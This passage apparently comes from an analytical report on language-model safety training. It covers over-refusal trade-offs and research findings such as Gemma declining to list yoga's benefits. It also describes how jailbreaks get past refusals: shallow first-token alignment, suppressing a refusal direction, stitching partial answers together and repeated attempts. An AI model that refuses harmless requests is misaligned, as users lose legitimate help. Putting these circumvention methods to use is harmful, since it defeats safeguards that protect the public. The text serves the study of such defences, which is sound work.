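| Safe answers, dual-use | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
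| Harmless prompts not over-refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% |

Astra did better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on all three measures. It was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol but refused 2.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% for Sol.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on the mix of requests and the harm at stake. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 biology requests carry a severe risk, the rest are harmless, and the rates in the table apply to both groups. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would prevent five or six unsafe answers and cause about 109 more unnecessary refusals. Most people would accept those extra refusals to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to stop someone from learning how shoplifters work, so a sensible limit on over-refusal has to vary with the subject.

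### Piecing partial answers together

One objection to safe completions is that someone could combine several permitted answers into something the model would never have provided at once. The training reward scores one answer to one prompt, so three answers could each earn a perfect safety score even if the three together would fail. A hard refusal at least gives the user nothing to build on. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question withheld the figures but told the user to ask the manufacturer for a data sheet that contains them. That is good advice for a licensed technician, but anyone else who can obtain the sheet could also get the figures this way.

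Refusal training doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a model that judges each question by its apparent intent will fully answer a harmless-looking part of a dangerous request. A model trained on safe completions should withhold actionable detail even when the question looks innocent, so a user who combined several of its overviews of a rental scam still wouldn't have a finished listing.

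This defence works best when the danger lies in a few precise details that the model can withhold. It is weaker when each fact is harmless and the difficulty lies in selecting and organising many of them. Developers then have to consider more than a single answer. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is clear only from the whole conversation. It also runs these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, and reports significant gains over earlier models.

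OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom the company flags as potentially high-risk. A chemistry teacher flagged by mistake would get more refusals than a colleague who asked the same questions. OpenAI would still not see anything that a dangerous user had asked another company's chatbot.

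## Why trained refusals can be circumvented

A jailbreak changes the input but not the model's parameters, so the same model refuses one version of a request and fully answers another. Careless training can cause this, but so can training that fully meets its objective. The reason is easiest to see by working out what the objective would produce if training succeeded completely.

### What ideal training produces

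For a single prompt, the training objective described earlier, with its reward r and its price β for moving away from the starting model, is a sum over all possible answers y:

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_start(y) ) ]

Here π(y) and π_start(y) are the probabilities of answer y in the model being trained and in the starting model. The ideal solution from Rafailov and colleagues, which can be called π*, is:

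π*(y) = π_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that nothing does better, rearrange the formula to r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_start(y) ) + β log Z and put this in place of r(y) in the first expression. The starting model cancels out, leaving:

β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical, so the best possible model is π*.

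Suppose, with invented figures, that the starting model answers a dangerous request harmfully with probability 0.2 and otherwise refuses. The harmful answer's reward is 5 points lower than a refusal's, and β is 1. Multiplying 0.2 by e^(−5) gives about 0.00135, while the figure for refusals stays at 0.8. After rescaling, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.00135 / 0.80135, or about 0.0017. If the reward model gives both answers the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and the harmful answer's probability stays at 0.2.

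| Reward of the harmful answer | Its probability after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 0.17% |
| 3 points lower | 1.2% |
| 1 point lower | 8.4% |
| Equal | 20% |
| 1 point higher | 40% |

Safety training protects only against requests that the reward model detects as dangerous. The reward model was trained on labelled comparisons, so when a request doesn't resemble those, it may give a harmful answer a higher reward than a refusal. Lowering the reward of every answer to a suspicious prompt by the same amount wouldn't help, because training depends only on the differences between those rewards.

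The starting model's probability of complying also varies by prompt. If it is 99% for some prompt, a reward gap of 5 points still leaves a 40% chance of a harmful answer.

The formula does not remove knowledge. If an accurate and an inaccurate harmful answer have equal rewards, and the accurate one was nine times as likely before training, it is still nine times as likely afterwards. When a model trained this way does comply with a harmful request, it can therefore be as competent as it would have been without the training.

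Real training falls short of this ideal. The objective averages over the training prompts, so the outcome on any other prompt also depends on how the language model generalises, even if the reward model would have scored every answer correctly. A fall from one harmful answer in five to one in 600 is still a large gain for the many users who ask plainly and accept a refusal. The problem is people who keep looking for inputs on which the reduction is smaller.

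### Refusals in the first few words

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment.

Researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to small chat models from Meta and Google. Meta's Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma used its own stock opening 96.7% of the time. The researchers then tested the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, and started each answer for them with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models can evidently already continue a refusal, so safety training only has to supply the opening.

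Researchers tested whether real training takes this shortcut by comparing the safety-trained models' predictions with the base models' at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The reason is that the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) · P(the rest | harmful opening)

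The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it begins one multiplied by the probability that it continues after that opening. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. People who write example answers have no reason to begin a harmful one and then refuse halfway. In RLHF, the reward applies to answers the model itself generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

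The ideal solution has the same weakness. If every continuation of a harmful opening gets the same low reward, the formula doesn't change the second factor, the probability of each continuation given that opening. A continuation that breaks off and refuses might get a higher reward, but the starting model rarely writes one. For example, if such refusals had a starting probability of 0.1% and a reward 5 points higher than other continuations, ideal training at β = 1 would raise their probability to only 13%.

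In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an explanation based on how models learn. Training on an example answer adjusts the parameters most where the model predicts the next token badly. After the words "I cannot help", a base model already predicts much of the remaining refusal, so most of the learning happens at the start. They prove this for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, assuming that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. When they measured two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, so the proof is an idealisation. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that RLHF concentrates learning on early tokens too, because they influence every later prediction.

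Further training on harmless data can also weaken shallow safety training by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on an ordinary dataset for summarising conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Adding a strong penalty for changing how the model generates the first five tokens of its answers kept the rate at 3.2% and barely reduced the quality of the summaries. Gemma's rate barely changed on the same data even without the penalty, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

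The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which the researchers chose as the closest open equivalents to commercial systems. The results don't establish how deep the safety training of a current commercial chatbot goes.

### The refusal direction

A language model internally represents each token it processes as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across this list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters by comparing the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests.

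"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al., 2024) identifies a direction in each tested model's internal activations that controls refusal. Suppressing this direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

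Removing the direction hardly changed the models' general ability. The largest Llama 3 model's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell more, by one to three and a half points in the largest model of each family. Refusal and knowledge are therefore largely separable in these models, as expected from the formula.

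Suppressing a direction requires access to a model's internal numbers, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. The result mainly shows that refusal depends on only a small part of the model. It is weaker evidence about why a particular wording gets past a refusal. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and that larger or proprietary models may differ.

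*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two 2025 papers that complicate this account. One found families of directions that can each control refusal. The other separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, and found that a model may still register a request as harmful internally while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. In such cases the model has generalised well enough to detect the harm, but detecting it doesn't lead to a refusal.

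*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and admissions that the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, but strengthening or weakening any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. Refusal may therefore behave as if a single setting controlled it, even if the model represents each kind separately.

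### Three training methods compared

Most studies of this kind examine finished chat models, so they can't show which features come from the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (September 2026) trained each of three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third used pairs of preferred and rejected answers with ORPO, a method that needs no reward model.

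The tests used two collections of harmful requests, WildJailbreak with 2,000 prompts and StrongREJECT with 420. Most of these use jailbreaks, although StrongREJECT includes some direct requests. A third set of 250 harmless prompts measured over-refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got through and the percentage of harmless requests that were refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
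|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Examples | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama | Examples with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama | Preference pairs | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma | Examples | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma | Examples with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma | Preference pairs | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen | Examples | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen | Examples with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
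| Qwen | Preference pairs | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Without any of this training, the models complied with between 51% and 59% of the WildJailbreak requests. Training on examples alone lowered that rate by only 8 to 16 percentage points and made the models refuse between a third and two thirds of the harmless prompts. Training on preference pairs gave the best protection overall, but those models still refused about a third of the harmless prompts.

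The training method also changed how the models computed a refusal. In all three models, the refusal direction after training on examples was more similar to the one after training on preference pairs than to the one after training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the signal separating harmful from harmless requests peaked in the later-middle layers after training on examples or preference pairs, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

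The researchers wanted a refusal mechanism that doesn't depend on a few components, leaves general ability intact, and allows small corrections. None of their methods produced one with all three properties. They also suggest that a model's internal structure explains which kinds of jailbreak succeed against it, but their evidence is a correlation across nine trained models, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it.

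Nguyen and colleagues excluded RLHF and other methods in which the model generates new answers during training, because these would have made the comparison less even. ORPO needs rejected answers, so it used a different set of about 11,000 prompts, and part of its advantage could come from that data. They trained only one size of each model. When they repeated a test on one model, its responses to 7% of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

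### Which layers carry refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari tried to locate the parameters responsible for refusal. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each made up of a safety-trained model and a model with the same structure but without safety training. They copied selected parameters from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how often the hybrid refused harmful prompts.

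Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, which processes each token separately. Copying all the MLP parameters produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying all the attention parameters. In a larger check on one pair, with 100 harmful prompts, the hybrid with copied MLP parameters refused 61 and the hybrid with copied attention parameters refused 8. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, so copying the MLP parameters transferred over-refusal along with the protection.

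The researchers then divided the MLP parameters into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that increased refusals the most. They did this for both pairs on three sets of prompts, and layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches.

That consistency is limited evidence. In the Llama pair, the middle layers alone produced at most 2 refusals in 30, and on one set of prompts they produced none and came first only through a tie-break. In the other pair, they tied with four other blocks on one set. In the larger check, they produced 13 refusals in 100, compared with 11 for the next-best block. The middle layers contribute more than their share to refusal, but other layers clearly contribute too.

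The blocks' effects also do not simply add up. In the larger check, six of the seven blocks together gave 64 refusals, and adding the last one reduced this to 61. Zong and colleagues kept only prompts that the trained model refused and the untrained one answered. This sharpens the contrast, but it means the counts do not represent ordinary use.

Nguyen and colleagues, who also used Llama 3.1 8B, found the strongest effects on refusal in late layers. The two results may be compatible, because one study copied stored parameters and the other altered activity while the model was running. A change in a middle layer could have its visible effect in later layers. Both results are consistent with a limited part of the network producing much of the refusal behavior, which would explain why further training can weaken refusals so easily. Neither result explains why only some rewordings get past a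 refusal.

### Training refusals to go deeper

If refusals fail because they depend on their opening words, developers can train models on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 such examples and trained the Llama 2 chat model on them together with ordinary requests. In half of the safety training, the harmful part was up to 100 tokens long.

Training the model on examples of recovering from a harmful opening directly addresses the gap in RLHF. In the earlier invented example, the starting model recovered 0.1% of the time, and ideal reinforcement learning raised that to 13%. If training on such examples first raised the starting rate to 20%, the same reward would then raise it to 97%.

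The researchers tested the model against three kinds of circumvention before and after the extra training. Success rates fell from between 37% and 84% to between 1% and 19%. The model's score for general helpfulness also fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The kind of circumvention least related to the training examples still succeeded nearly one time in five. The researchers tested only one small model, which had already had safety training.

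Later papers pursue the same aim. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) orders the training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, its measure of how strongly training suppresses the text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, so a developer could check them partway through and stop the answer.

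Lyu and colleagues argue that training should teach a model to recover at any point in an answer, rather than target depth. A model tends to continue whatever it has been writing, and this can work against safety at any position. Their first attempt at such training helped against some forms of circumvention but was only competitive with existing methods on others.

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) prefer to move away from refusal phrases. They invented a kind and honest character, had a language model answer about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires in that role, and trained other models on expanded versions of the answers plus a small number of refusals. They report that this protected models against unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak better than ordinary refusal training did, and with less over-refusal. The gains were less consistent for models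 that had already had instruction training, which are the models commercial developers usually work with.

### Reasoning about the written policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series models, changes the reasoning these models write before they answer. The model first learns to reproduce reasoning about the written policy from the prompt alone. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a grading model that has access to the policy. Safe-completion training later reused much of this method, including the first stage.

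A written policy gives reasons, which comparisons don't. A model that works out what an answer would enable someone to do should depend less on whether the request looks like those in its training data. It also no longer has to decide whether to refuse within its opening phrase. *ShallowDefend* (2026) offers some support for this with a related method that trains a model to assess a conversation before replying. The effect of the training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards.

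However, reasoning is still text that the model generates, so the probability formula applies to the reasoning and the answer together. The reasoning can misstate a rule, mistake the purpose of a request or rely on a false claim about the user. It also reproduces any fault in the policy. For example, OpenAI trained o3 this way, and o3's inconsistent answers to the fireworks question came from a policy based on apparent intent.

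Nguyen and colleagues provide a rough independent test of deliberative alignment by training models with reasoning. Compared with training on plain examples, training with reasoning cut the share of StrongREJECT requests that succeeded against Llama from 34.3% to 6.7%, and it reduced over-refusal in all three models. On WildJailbreak, it improved Llama's result by less than three points and did not improve Qwen's. These small models learned from reasoning written by GPT-4o, without OpenAI's written policy or any reinforcement learning, so deliberative alignment itself may do better. Still, the results suggest that training a model to reason about safety can work well against one set of jailbreaks and barely help against another.

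### Scores on known jailbreaks

OpenAI tests its models by inserting known jailbreaks into prompts from its other safety tests and having its usual graders check the answers. The October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card gives these not_unsafe scores for ChatGPT's default model:

| Prompts | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 0.926 | 0.957 |
| Violence | 0.942 | 0.968 |
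| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.967 | 0.981 |
| Sexual content | 0.954 | 0.969 |

For nonviolent crime, unsafe answers fell from 7.4% to 4.3% of tests. OpenAI built its lower-scoring test of illegal activity from hard cases, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The company didn't publish the number of jailbreak prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much of the improvement might be due to chance.

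An average score of 0.957 could mean that every jailbreak in the test fails about 96% of the time, or that most never work and a few always do. In the second case, anyone who learns which ones work can use them on every request. People trying to circumvent a refusal look for inputs that work, so their success depends more on the model's weakest points than on its average score.

Developers have had time to train against known jailbreaks. Labellers can compare answers to these prompts, so the reward model learns to score safe answers well above unsafe ones. That gap may be small for a new jailbreak, and good test results on known jailbreaks are weak evidence that it is large. In the September 2026 comparison, the Llama model trained with reasoning let through 6.7% of requests on StrongREJECT and 45.3% on WildJailbreak, so a developer who tested it only on StrongREJECT would have missed the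 higher rate.

The number of attempts matters too. If each jailbreak attempt had a 1% chance of working, independent of the others, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. A successful jailbreak can then spread to people who could not have found it themselves.

Developers can get better evidence of how far the training generalises by keeping whole families of jailbreaks out of training and using them only for testing, as Pang and colleagues did on a small scale. They can also pay people to look for new jailbreaks before release. Both methods cover only the jailbreaks that someone has thought of by then. Pang and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both remain vulnerable to jailbreaks discovered later, and that keeping up requires continually collecting and labelling new examples.

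## Adding new risks to GPT-5 in October 2025

A developer may need to keep training a model after its release because new jailbreaks appear or because it identifies a harm that its tests had never covered. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to address two such harms. One was emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The other arose in conversations with people who showed signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (extreme energy and poor judgement).

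OpenAI did not have tests for mental health or emotional reliance when it released the previous version of GPT-5 on 15 August. It later ran its new tests on that version, which produced disallowed content in 73% of the mental health cases and 49% of the emotional reliance cases.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) divides the work into five steps: define the problem, measure it, validate the approach with outside experts, reduce the risk, and keep measuring. The update also covered self-harm, which OpenAI was already testing for.

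### Defining the risks

Labellers and grading models need a description of what counts as a bad answer before they can mark one down. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing warning signs in a conversation and good and bad responses. It also revised its Model Spec to state more explicitly that the model should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to distress.

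OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies with intense symptoms. It believed its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form of depression. For emotional reliance, the guide had to separate healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is hard to judge from text alone, because someone who writes to ChatGPT every night may be withdrawing from friends, or may be caring for a sick child while everyone else is asleep.

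In one of the sample answers OpenAI published, the model responds to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. It acknowledges the fear but says clearly that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor. It gives the 988 crisis line specifically for users in the United States, which avoids the hotline mistake in OpenAI's earlier training data.

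In another, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them. But it also says it is available at any time and ends with a question that invites another message. One clinician might give this reply a lower score for encouraging dependence, while another might think a less warm reply would drive the user away.

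OpenAI also has a commercial interest in where it draws this line. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT.

### Measuring rare conversations

OpenAI gave these initial estimates of how often the warning signs appear:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
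|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, the estimates correspond to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups, with some overlap.

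Conversations this rare are difficult to count. Suppose that a detector has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of the messages with signs of suicidal thinking, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes over 99% of the rest. The share of its alarms that are right, called its precision, is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / ( sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) )

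At a prevalence of 0.05%, a million messages include 500 with such signs, and the detector finds 495 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,500, which adds 9,995 false alarms. About 5% of its 10,490 alarms are therefore correct. For psychosis and mania, at 0.01% of messages, just under 1% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Counting the alarms would suggest that about 1% of messages showed suicidal thinking, 21 times the true figure. Subtracting the expected false alarms helps only if OpenAI knows their rate very precisely. If it believed the detector wrongly flagged 0.95% of ordinary messages when the actual rate was 1%, its corrected estimate would be twice the real prevalence. If it believed the rate was 1.05%, the estimate would fall to zero.

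OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and that it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. It did not publish the accuracy of its detectors, so outsiders can't put a margin of error on the estimates.

For this reason, OpenAI also tests models before release on conversations chosen for their difficulty, with more than 1,000 for each of the three areas. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as typically very long and already containing bad replies from past models. They test whether a model can recover when a conversation has gone wrong.

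OpenAI has since tried to estimate, before release, how often a model will fail in ordinary use. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated, for example, that 0.056% of replies might break its harassment policy. OpenAI calls the method experimental and reports that the estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

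### The clinicians and their disagreements

OpenAI used a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries to validate its guides and the model's answers. Over several months, more than 170 of them wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's responses, rated their safety or advised on the general approach. OpenAI does not report how many did each job, how long each job took or which parts of their work were used in training.

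Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. The tasks differed, but this range overlaps with the one in the RLHF studies that Casper and colleagues cite, so using expert raters did not remove the problem of disagreement.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

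κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each judge half of all answers undesirable, they agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48. If they each judge only 20% of answers undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68%, and 74% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.19. OpenAI describes the clinicians' reliability as fair but doesn't publish the share of answers each clinician judged undesirable, which is needed to calculate kappa.

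When experts disagree this often, someone has to decide which view the model should learn. Averaging their ratings favours the majority, and following the written guide favours whoever decided its final wording. The published account doesn't explain how OpenAI resolved disputes.

### Training and results

OpenAI then gave the model further post-training. The October version came seven weeks after the August one. The company did not disclose the training method, the number of examples or the amount of computing power. It also changed the product by expanding access to crisis hotlines, rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and adding reminders to take breaks.

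Automated graders compared the October model with the August one:

| Area | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |

OpenAI also estimated that, in real use since August, answers that fell short of its guides had become 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations, about 80% less common for emotional reliance and 65% less common for self-harm and suicide. The self-harm and suicide figure reflects additional safeguards as well as the new model, so that reduction can't all be attributed to training.

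The clinicians used a different baseline, the older GPT-4o, and found 39% fewer undesired answers about mental health, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide.

The automated gains are larger partly because OpenAI again built its tests from cases where existing models had failed, which left the August model a lot of room to improve. The same guides shaped the training and defined success in the tests, so a model that learned them well would score highly even where many clinicians would have written a different guide.

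The 92% figure is also easy to misread. In its announcement, OpenAI describes it as compliance with desired behaviour, but in the addendum it lists a nearly identical 0.926 as a not_unsafe score. A reply could be rated not unsafe and still do little to help a frightened person.

Clinicians' judgements depend less on OpenAI's graders, but the company does not say whether the reviewers knew which model had written each answer. Because they compared the October model with GPT-4o, it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the October update. OpenAI says GPT-5 had already improved on GPT-4o by more than 25% in August. If that figure and the clinicians' 39% came from comparable tests, the October model would have given at most 19% fewer undesired responses than the August one. The tests probably weren't comparable, so this calculation only shows why the two sets of results shouldn't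 be added together.

Disagreement among raters could also make the clinicians' figures understate the reduction in bad answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of GPT-4o's answers and 10% of the new model's were bad, and that each clinician misjudged 15% of answers at random. Two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time. They would mark 36% of the old model's answers and 22% of the new one's as undesired, a reduction of 39% when the real reduction was 67%. But if clinicians disagree because they have different ideas of good care, there is no single true figure to measure.

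### Side effects

Training changes parameters that a model also uses for other tasks, so an update for emotional reliance could make the model worse at something unrelated. In the October addendum, 12 of the 13 scores for disallowed content rose, including those for illegal activity. The score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and scores on two tests with images fell by half a percentage point or less.

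The model also did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44, and its rate of hallucination, or made-up answers, rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

The extremism result could easily be chance. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, but on a test with 120, the two scores would mean 112 and 111 safe answers. When OpenAI reported scores for the same two models in November, the extremism score had risen from 0.922 to 0.978, and the two image tests no longer showed a decline.

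Some of the improvements were just as unstable. On one of the self-harm tests, for users who express intent, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 in the October results, but both models scored 0.893 in November. The August model's score for emotional reliance was 0.507 in the first document and 0.688 in the second, which reduces the apparent gain from 47 points to 30. The large improvement in mental health remained, with the August model scoring 0.251 and the October model 0.944.

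Later scores suggest that a small change may not mean much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a fall in the extremism score from 1.000 to 0.943 and treats it as statistically insignificant. The card's scores are consistent with a test of 53 prompts, in which case the fall would amount to three answers.

Chance is a less plausible explanation for the factual results. If each model answered 4,000 questions once, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.1 percentage points. A two-point fall in accuracy could be due to chance, but a three-point rise in hallucinations is less likely to be. Rounding makes the size of both changes uncertain. The November addendum did not repeat the test.

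The published data can't show whether the lower scores are noise or a side effect of the update. Even if the decline is real, safety training may not have caused it, because OpenAI has not said what else changed between the two versions. OpenAI could find out by training two copies of the same model, one with the new safety data and one without, and running each test several times.

The grader can also make a side effect appear where none exists. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI investigated the drop and traced it to requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows.

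A more likely problem with this update is excessive caution. A model trained to detect emotional reliance might lecture a user who only meant to thank it, and one trained to detect delusions might treat an unusual religious belief as a symptom. Neither of OpenAI's October documents reports a rate for such mistakes.

### Repeating the work for later models

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future releases. The first results showed that the improvement did not automatically carry over to other models. These not_unsafe scores come from the November addendum and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

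| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, November | 0.684 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December | 0.915 | 0.955 |

GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version, still failed more than half of the mental health tests in November. OpenAI could have missed this if it had tested only the default model. GPT-5.1 Instant also lost some of the October gains. Like the tests, early measurements in real use suggested that it had become worse on emotional reliance, but they showed a slight improvement on mental health. OpenAI had low confidence in both measurements because the relevant conversations were so rare.

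By March 2026, some of the earlier tests had become too easy to show differences between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so conversations can go in different directions. The score is the share of the model's messages that stay within the policy, not the share of conversations without a bad message.

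On these tests, ChatGPT's default models have scored above 0.96 for both new risks since GPT-5.3 Instant. Self-harm, the older risk, has been more difficult. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 for self-harm, a statistically significant fall from 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The company saw no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

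GPT-5.3 Instant's score on the self-harm measure has also changed, from 0.911 in March to 0.924 in May and 0.816 in August. These scores come from different system cards, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model got worse. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on both emotional reliance and self-harm in its tests for users under 18.

Outsiders have little information for checking these scores. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that OpenAI revealed almost nothing about the contents of its tests beyond the category names.

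The study by Stamatis and colleagues provides a partial outside check on OpenAI's self-harm scores. In it, GPT-5.1 gave far more harmful answers to ten prompts than GPT-5 did. OpenAI's own text-based scores, however, changed by less than three points between the October version of GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5.1 Instant, and between the two Thinking models. Ten prompts are too few to prove that OpenAI's tests missed a serious decline, but a company that relied only on its own scores would have had no reason to look for one.

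## What a round of safety retraining costs

OpenAI did not disclose how much computing its October 2025 update took, and few companies publish such figures for safety training alone. Critics nevertheless often say that retraining a model for each new risk takes a lot of computing. Published costs of other training runs allow a rough check of that claim. A round of retraining needs prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, labels on the answers, an updated reward model, reinforcement learning and new tests. Computing is only part of this work, and a company with several models in service has to repeat some of it for each one.

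### Counting the operations

Developers train language models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. They measure computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

To process one token, a model with N parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training on a token takes about 6N. The extra 4N comes from working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change.

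Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that typically uses four models. Besides the model in training, it needs the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. If all four have N parameters, each generated token costs:

| Step | Models that do the work | Operations per token |
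|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | Model in training | 2N |
| Scoring it | Starting model, reward model, value model | 6N |
| Updating the parameters | Model in training, value model | 12N |

The total is 20N per token, or 20NT for T tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters that generates a billion tokens, this gives:

20 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 1.4 × 10^21 operations

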